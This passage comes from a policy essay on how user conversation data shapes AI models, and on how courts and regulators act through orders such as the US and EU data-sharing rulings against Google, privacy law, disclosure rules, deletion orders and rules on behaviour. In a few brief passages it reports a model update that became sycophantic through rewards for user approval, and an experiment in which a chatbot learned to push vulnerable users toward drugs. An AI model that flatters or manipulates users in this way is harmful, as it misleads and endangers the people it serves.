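| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 1 million conversations with 25 models | Chatbot Arena and a public demonstration site |
| ShareLM | Over 2.3 million conversations | Mostly existing collections, including WildChat, plus volunteers with a browser plugin |
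| compar:IA | Over 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes by February 2026 | Visitors to a government website |

These collections are small compared with what a leading operator can gather. If each of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users in April 2025 had just one conversation a week, OpenAI could gather as many conversations in about 20 minutes as WildChat's first release gathered in about a year. Small collections can still be useful. Kleine Buening and colleagues improved four open models with 14,000 WildChat conversations.

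The contributors are also unusual. Ai2, the research institute behind WildChat, says its chatbot mainly attracted developers and others connected to IT, and that anonymity may have encouraged conversations people would avoid on a site that required registration. Most public data of this kind is in English, a gap that compar:IA helps to address. It has had more than 300,000 users in France and is expanding to Denmark, Sweden and Lithuania, according to the Digital Public Goods Alliance, which keeps a register of open technology.

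The ShareLM plugin lets people share their conversations with almost no effort. It records conversations on supported sites, lets users rate them, and waits 24 hours before uploading so that users can delete anything private. It still had few users when Don-Yehiya and colleagues described it. Users can ask to have a conversation removed after publication, but someone has probably downloaded a copy by then. An earlier plugin, ShareGPT, collected over 400,000 conversations and published 90,000 before its service shut down.

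*Flywheel design space* proposes a more permanent arrangement. People who use a public AI service could press a button to add a conversation to an open repository, and cooperatives organised by region, language or profession could later manage the data. Members would choose their cooperatives, perhaps once a year, and let them decide when to release data and on what terms. This would take less effort than deciding about every conversation, but it remains a proposal, and a cooperative would still need enough members to produce useful data.

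### Users' data against the operator's weights

Users can change a model's behaviour without coordinating with each other. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026) describes a loop in which people choose a model that suits their politics, and the model then moves towards the average feedback of the people who chose it. A second force, whose strength the operator could set, pulls each model back towards a shared neutral position.

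In a simplified example, user feedback pulls a model towards its users' average position on a political scale, 0.6, while the operator pulls it towards neutral, 0. Suppose each force is proportional to the model's distance from its target. If the forces are equally strong, the model settles at 0.3. If 1% of users then agree to raise their feedback by a whole point, the average rises to 0.61 and the model settles at 0.305. If the operator instead doubles the pull towards neutral, the model settles at 0.2, a shift 20 times as large as the one the users achieved. A single user among a million, making the same change alone, would move the model by 0.0000005.

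A group that uses a rare signal can have influence far out of proportion to its size, but only over cases that contain the signal, and only until the operator filters it out. Getting the attention of the operator's staff may work better than sending data. At Tesla, judging by former annotators' accounts, one video of a failure may have more effect than thousands of recorded driver takeovers.

When users give their data to another organisation, the original operator can't filter it out. But they influence a different system, and that organisation chooses how to filter and weight the data unless the users belong to something like a cooperative.

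## What courts and regulators can change

Users can withhold their data or give it to a competitor, but they can't inspect an operator's records or make it delete a model. Courts and regulators can do both. Their tools reach different decisions:

| Decision | Legal tool | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the data | Orders to share it | The American and European orders against Google |
| What an operator may collect and use | Data protection law | The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) |
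| What it must disclose | Training-data summaries | The EU's AI Act, California's AB 2013 |
| What it must delete | Deletion orders | The US case against the photo app Ever |
| How the system may behave | Safety and conduct rules | Vehicle recalls, bans on harmful manipulation |

### The American order against Google

After finding that Google had illegally protected its search monopoly, Judge Mehta entered a final judgment in December 2025. It requires Google to share the user data behind two of its ranking systems, Glue and RankEmbed, along with some information about its index. Google must also supply competitors with search results and search ads.

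Google does not have to share its algorithms or most of its advertising data. According to the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), the judge refused to order Google to share that advertising data because the government hadn't shown how doing so would increase competition in search ads.

Only a "Qualified Competitor" can receive the data. To qualify, a company has to meet security standards, accept regular privacy and security audits, pose no risk to national security, and show that it plans to invest and compete. The government decides which companies qualify, with advice from a Technical Committee.

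Google also wanted competitors to requalify every year, which the government called "unnecessary red tape". Judge Mehta sided with Google. He reasoned that a company might get the data and then drop its plans to compete, and that Google's users could be harmed before an audit revealed this. He expected established competitors such as Microsoft, DuckDuckGo and OpenAI to requalify easily.

The judgment covers AI products if one of their main functions is answering questions on a wide variety of topics from publicly available information. That includes general chatbots but not the AI features in Google Photos, for example. Google had argued that the judgment should exclude AI products because the case was about search. The judge replied that Google could then use the same tactics to dominate the new market.

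He also restricted the contracts that bring Google its data. Google may no longer sign exclusive distribution deals, and its agreements with browser makers, phone makers and wireless carriers must end after one year. These rules could matter more than the data sharing, because people rarely switch search engines even when results get visibly worse. A competitor that becomes the default on a popular phone gains searches, including recent and rare ones that a shared dataset may lack.

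### The stay and the appeals

In May 2026, Judge Mehta refused Google's request to suspend parts of the judgment during its appeal, as MLex's *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit* (2026) reports. Data sharing was still months away, so nobody had a "concrete point of reference" for the harm it might cause. Google can ask again, and it will have time to do so because the Justice Department must give 45 days' notice before any competitor can start receiving data or search results.

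Both sides have appealed. Google wants the appeals court to overturn the finding that it broke the law, arguing that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws", according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Reverse Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). The government wants to stop Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). The states that joined the case also want to ban Google from paying to be the default search engine. Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default* reports their argument that, without a ban, Google can use the profits of its illegal conduct to buy future defaults.

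The Justice Department and Google jointly asked the appeals court to hear the case as early as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. The two sides are still arguing in the trial court about what the judgment requires. Google says the government's proposed measures go beyond what the judge intended, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

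### The European order

Article 6(11) of the EU's Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest online platforms, has required Google since March 2024 to share anonymised ranking, query, click and view data with other search engines. The EU didn't need to win an antitrust case before imposing this duty.

Google began licensing a dataset the day before the duty took effect, but almost nobody bought it. The main problem, described in *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* (Rijo, 2026), was that Google included a query only if at least 30 signed-in users had entered exactly the same text in the previous 13 months. This removed between 90% and 100% of distinct queries, according to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*. Competitors therefore got very little data on rare queries, where they had the most to gain.

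In July 2026 the Commission adopted detailed instructions for complying with Article 6(11):

| | Google's original dataset | The Commission's instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Age of data on delivery | 4.5 months on average | As recent as Google's own systems allow, but at least seven days |
| Treatment of rare queries | Removed unless 30 users typed the same text | Removed if they contain rare words or are unusually long |
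| AI chatbots | Excluded | Eligible if they offer search |
| Longest period of access | Three years | Five years |
| Basis of price | Value of the data | Cost of sharing it, plus a reasonable return |

The new filter removes any query containing a word that fewer than 50 people have used, according to *Searches with words used by under 50 people won't reach Google rivals* (Rijo, 2026). "Pasadena Ethiopian Restaurant", which researchers thought nobody had entered before, would probably pass because each of its words is common, but the filter would remove a search for someone with a very unusual surname.

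The seven-day delay limits what competitors can learn about current events. After an earthquake, for example, they would receive Google's click data a week later, when most people had stopped searching for news of it.

To qualify, a chatbot or search engine must average at least 50,000 monthly search users in the EU. It must also have offered search there for two years or have raised more than €50 million. These conditions keep out companies that only want the data, but also exclude small start-ups with good technology and little money.

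The Commission has decided that chatbots qualify to receive the data, but recipients may use it only to improve search. OpenAI, for example, could use it to improve how ChatGPT finds web pages, but not to train the general-purpose model that writes the answers, which is the part of a chatbot that most determines how it talks to people.

The instructions are binding, and Google must start sharing in January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026). This type of proceeding can't lead to a fine, but the Commission can open a separate investigation if Google doesn't comply. Google challenged the order in the EU's court in Luxembourg on 29 September 2026 and asked the court to suspend it, according to The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026).

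### The privacy objection

Google says the order would force it to share people's "private search history without sufficient anonymization" (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data*). It also objects that users haven't agreed to this and may not know about it (Euronews, 2026, *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'*).

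This worry has a good precedent. In 2006 the internet company AOL published search logs without users' names, and journalists identified some of the users by reading their searches in sequence. A person who looks up a street, a rare illness and a local school may reveal their identity without typing their name.

The Commission's instructions make this harder. Google must remove account names, IP addresses and exact times, and may link at most three of a user's searches. It must place every user in a group of at least 1,000 people with the same location, device type and language, and 95% of users will be in groups of at least 29,000. Recipients must keep the data separate from their other records, may not try to identify anyone, and must pass an independent audit before they receive the data and at least once a year afterwards.

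The Commission strengthened these protections after consulting the public. Its April draft required groups of only 50 and included the time of each search, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The European Commission Hits the Nail on the Head*. The article points out that a query made entirely of common words can still be unique. This gap remains because queries are judged by their words. Removing every unique query would protect people better, but it would also remove most of the data that competitors need.

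The law also protects people who search more than the people they search for. If someone searches for the footballer Kylian Mbappé, Google has to hide who searched but not the name Mbappé. Talus (2026), who chairs the European Data Protection Board, notes that the GDPR still covers the personal data of people who appear in the queries. She adds that the Commission's method might not be enough to anonymise data in other circumstances. Rijo (2026) reports that one lawyer thinks the board's comments conflict with its own guidance on anonymisation.

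The order looks much safer than AOL's release, because only audited companies will get the data and they can't publish it. Some risk remains, and Google is right that a leak would be irreversible. But Google's own method protected users by removing nearly everything useful to its competitors, so Google has a commercial stake in how much is removed.

### Who checks Google's figures?

Google will prepare the data, run the filters and report what this costs. It will earn almost nothing from sharing, because the price covers little more than its costs, and it may lose users to the companies that receive the data. According to Wolters Kluwer's article, this gives Google a strong incentive to delay or to make the data less useful. Competitors have no temporary access to the data while they dispute the price with Google.

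DuckDuckGo, which hopes to receive the data, complains that recipients face strict audits while nobody outside Google audits Google's filters and costs. Its policy manager, Aurélien Mähl, said the data-sharing duty "lives and dies on enforcement" (Rijo, 2026, *Google faces no external audit on EU search data, DuckDuckGo says*). DuckDuckGo would benefit from cheap, detailed data, but an independent audit of Google's filters would address its complaint without weakening privacy. The audit would also show whether the filters protect people as well as the Commission expects.

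### Trade secrets and incentives

Google has also objected that competitors could use shared data to copy its technology. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, testified in 2025 that the government's original proposals would let others reverse-engineer its search engine. Click data does reveal some information about Google's ranking, because it shows where Google placed each page. With enough of this data, a competitor could imitate the results for many queries without knowing how Google produced them.

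Neither order requires Google to share its algorithms, and the Commission forbids recipients from systematically replicating Google's results. An auditor will find that rule hard to apply, because a search engine that learns from Google's click data will often rank the same page first without copying, since it is the best page.

Hagiu and Wright raise a different concern, that forced sharing weakens the incentive to compete for users. Suppose an operator expects a new user's data to earn it €3. It can afford to lose up to €3 attracting that user. If sharing cuts the data's value to €1, the operator will offer a smaller discount, and early users will be worse off. Competitors may also invest less if they can rely on someone else's data.

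This concern is strongest for young markets such as chat assistants, where companies still spend heavily to attract users. It is weaker for Google Search, which collects clicks as a by-product of a profitable business and would need them for its own ranking anyway. Prüfer and Schottmüller's model suggests that keeping a competitor in the market could give Google more reason to innovate. The Commission's five-year limit also gives recipients a reason to build something of their own.

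### What shared data can't change

Shared click data has the biases of the system that collected it, so a competitor that trains on it will tend to repeat Google's ranking mistakes. The competitor will know where each result appeared, so it can partly correct for the effect of position on clicks, but the data won't include any clicks on pages that Google never showed.

The privacy filters also bias the shared data. Suppose a region has 400 Hungarian speakers who search on phones. They are too few to form a group of 1,000, so Google has to describe their location more vaguely or leave out their searches. Their searches are therefore less likely to be included than searches in the main local language. As a result, the data may be weakest for small linguistic groups, whom large search engines may already serve poorly.

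Sharing data also gives users no say in how Google or the recipients use it. Google still decides how much its ranking relies on clicks, and each recipient decides this for its own system. A privacy-focused search engine might give little weight to long visits, while a chatbot company might prefer pages that keep a conversation going. Users gain influence only if they care enough about these differences to switch services.

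### Privacy law and training on chats

Data protection law applies to the data before any company trains on it or shares it. Under the GDPR, an operator needs a legal basis to train on chats that contain personal data. This can be consent or legitimate interests, among others, and Google relies on legitimate interests for Gemini in the EU and UK. An operator that uses this basis has to show that its interest is lawful, that training on the chats is necessary for it, and that users' interests and rights don't outweigh it. Users also have a right to object, which helps explain why Meta's objection form isn't available everywhere.

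The rules are stricter for information about health, religion, sexuality and political opinions. People mention these in ordinary chats, often without planning to, so an operator can't easily separate sensitive conversations from the rest.

A regulator that enforces these rules changes the mix of training data but doesn't choose the new mix. If training on user data had to be off by default, an operator could pay a balanced panel for data or use data from whoever opted in. Both approaches would comply with the law, and they could produce quite different assistants.

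### Disclosure

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. The Commission's template has a section on user data. A company must say whether it trained on people's interactions with the model, and whether it used data from its other products. If it did, it must describe those products in general terms.

California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of the datasets they used. The summary must cover the data's sources, whether the data includes personal information, when the developer collected it, and how they cleaned or modified it. For labelled data, the developer must also describe the types of labels.

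People can learn from these summaries that their chats may be in the training data, but not how those chats affected the model. OpenAI's sycophantic update of April 2025, for example, added a reward based on users' ratings. The answers about user data in a European summary could have been the same before and after this change. A Californian summary might have listed thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels, but not how much they counted.

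The AI Act also requires companies to keep technical documentation on general-purpose models and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. It must cover how they selected and filtered the data, their main design choices, and "what the model is designed to optimise for". An official reading this could ask why a company had started rewarding its model for winning approval. The public can't see the documentation, partly because companies treat such details as trade secrets.

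### Deletion orders

American regulators have sometimes ordered companies to delete models as well as data. In the best-known case, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, alleged that Everalbum, the owner of the photo storage app Ever, had misled users about facial recognition and used their photos to develop the technology. In a 2021 settlement, Everalbum agreed to delete the models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos and videos. In 2022, the company formerly called Weight Watchers accepted a similar requirement over an app that had collected children's data without their parents' permission.

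In a December 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board said that European regulators may order a company to erase unlawfully used data or, if necessary, the model trained on it.

Deleting the model removes the benefit of breaking the rules, which a fine may not do. A company that gains $50 million from a model and pays a $5 million fine still profits. The threat of losing the model therefore gives operators a strong reason to record whose data they used and on what terms.

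An order to delete improperly obtained data and the models trained on it becomes difficult to apply when new models are built from older ones. A company on Composer's five-hour cycle could produce 144 versions in a month. If each version continued from the last, a month of improperly obtained data could affect all of them and every later version. Older models also write training examples for newer ones, so their influence can survive after the company deletes the original data and the first model. A regulator has to decide which later models the order should cover, and it may hesitate to include one that millions of people rely on.

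Even a complete deletion does not restrict how the company builds the replacement. The company could collect the same kind of data with proper consent, reward the same behaviour, and end up with much the same model.

### Rules on behaviour

A regulator can also set requirements for the finished system without regulating the data. When Tesla recalled cars that rolled through stop signs, the regulator objected to the behaviour itself, so the same objection would apply if a car had learned it from customers' driving. Tesla would then have to change how it trained or checked the car.

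The AI Act has rules of this kind for other systems. It bans AI that uses manipulative techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause significant harm, and AI that harmfully exploits people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. A chatbot that learned to encourage its most suggestible users to take drugs, as one did in Williams and colleagues' experiment, might well break these rules, even if its operator had only meant to reward helpful replies. Another article addresses feedback loops directly, requiring developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release to reduce the risk that biased outputs will distort the systems' future inputs.

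The EU's Digital Services Act regulates the design of recommendation systems more closely. The largest platforms must assess the risks their systems create and take steps to reduce them. They must also offer at least one way of ranking posts that doesn't rely on profiling the user, so people can refuse a feed built from their past behaviour.

The law could in principle limit the weight on approval, but such a limit would be easy to avoid. Suppose a rule capped that weight at 30%, so that the reward was 0.7 × quality + 0.3 × approval. A company that multiplied all its approval scores by three would comply, but its reward would equal 0.7 × quality + 0.9 × the original approval score, giving approval 56% of the total weight. Regulators would also have to control how the company measured quality and approval, and they know less about this than the company does.

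Rules on behaviour avoid that problem, so they influence labelling and reward choices more effectively than orders to share, disclose or delete data do. But violations are hard to detect, because a model can pass ordinary tests while treating a small group of users badly.

Regulators can partly fix this with their power to demand information. NHTSA asked Tesla for every software change related to its cars' traffic violations, and it could also ask for the instructions given to annotators. A regulator of chat assistants could require an operator to report how its model's advice varies with details about the user, and to hand over the reward weights if the differences looked harmful. The operator would still choose how to retrain the model, but it would have to show that the new version better treated the users whom the differences seemed to harm.
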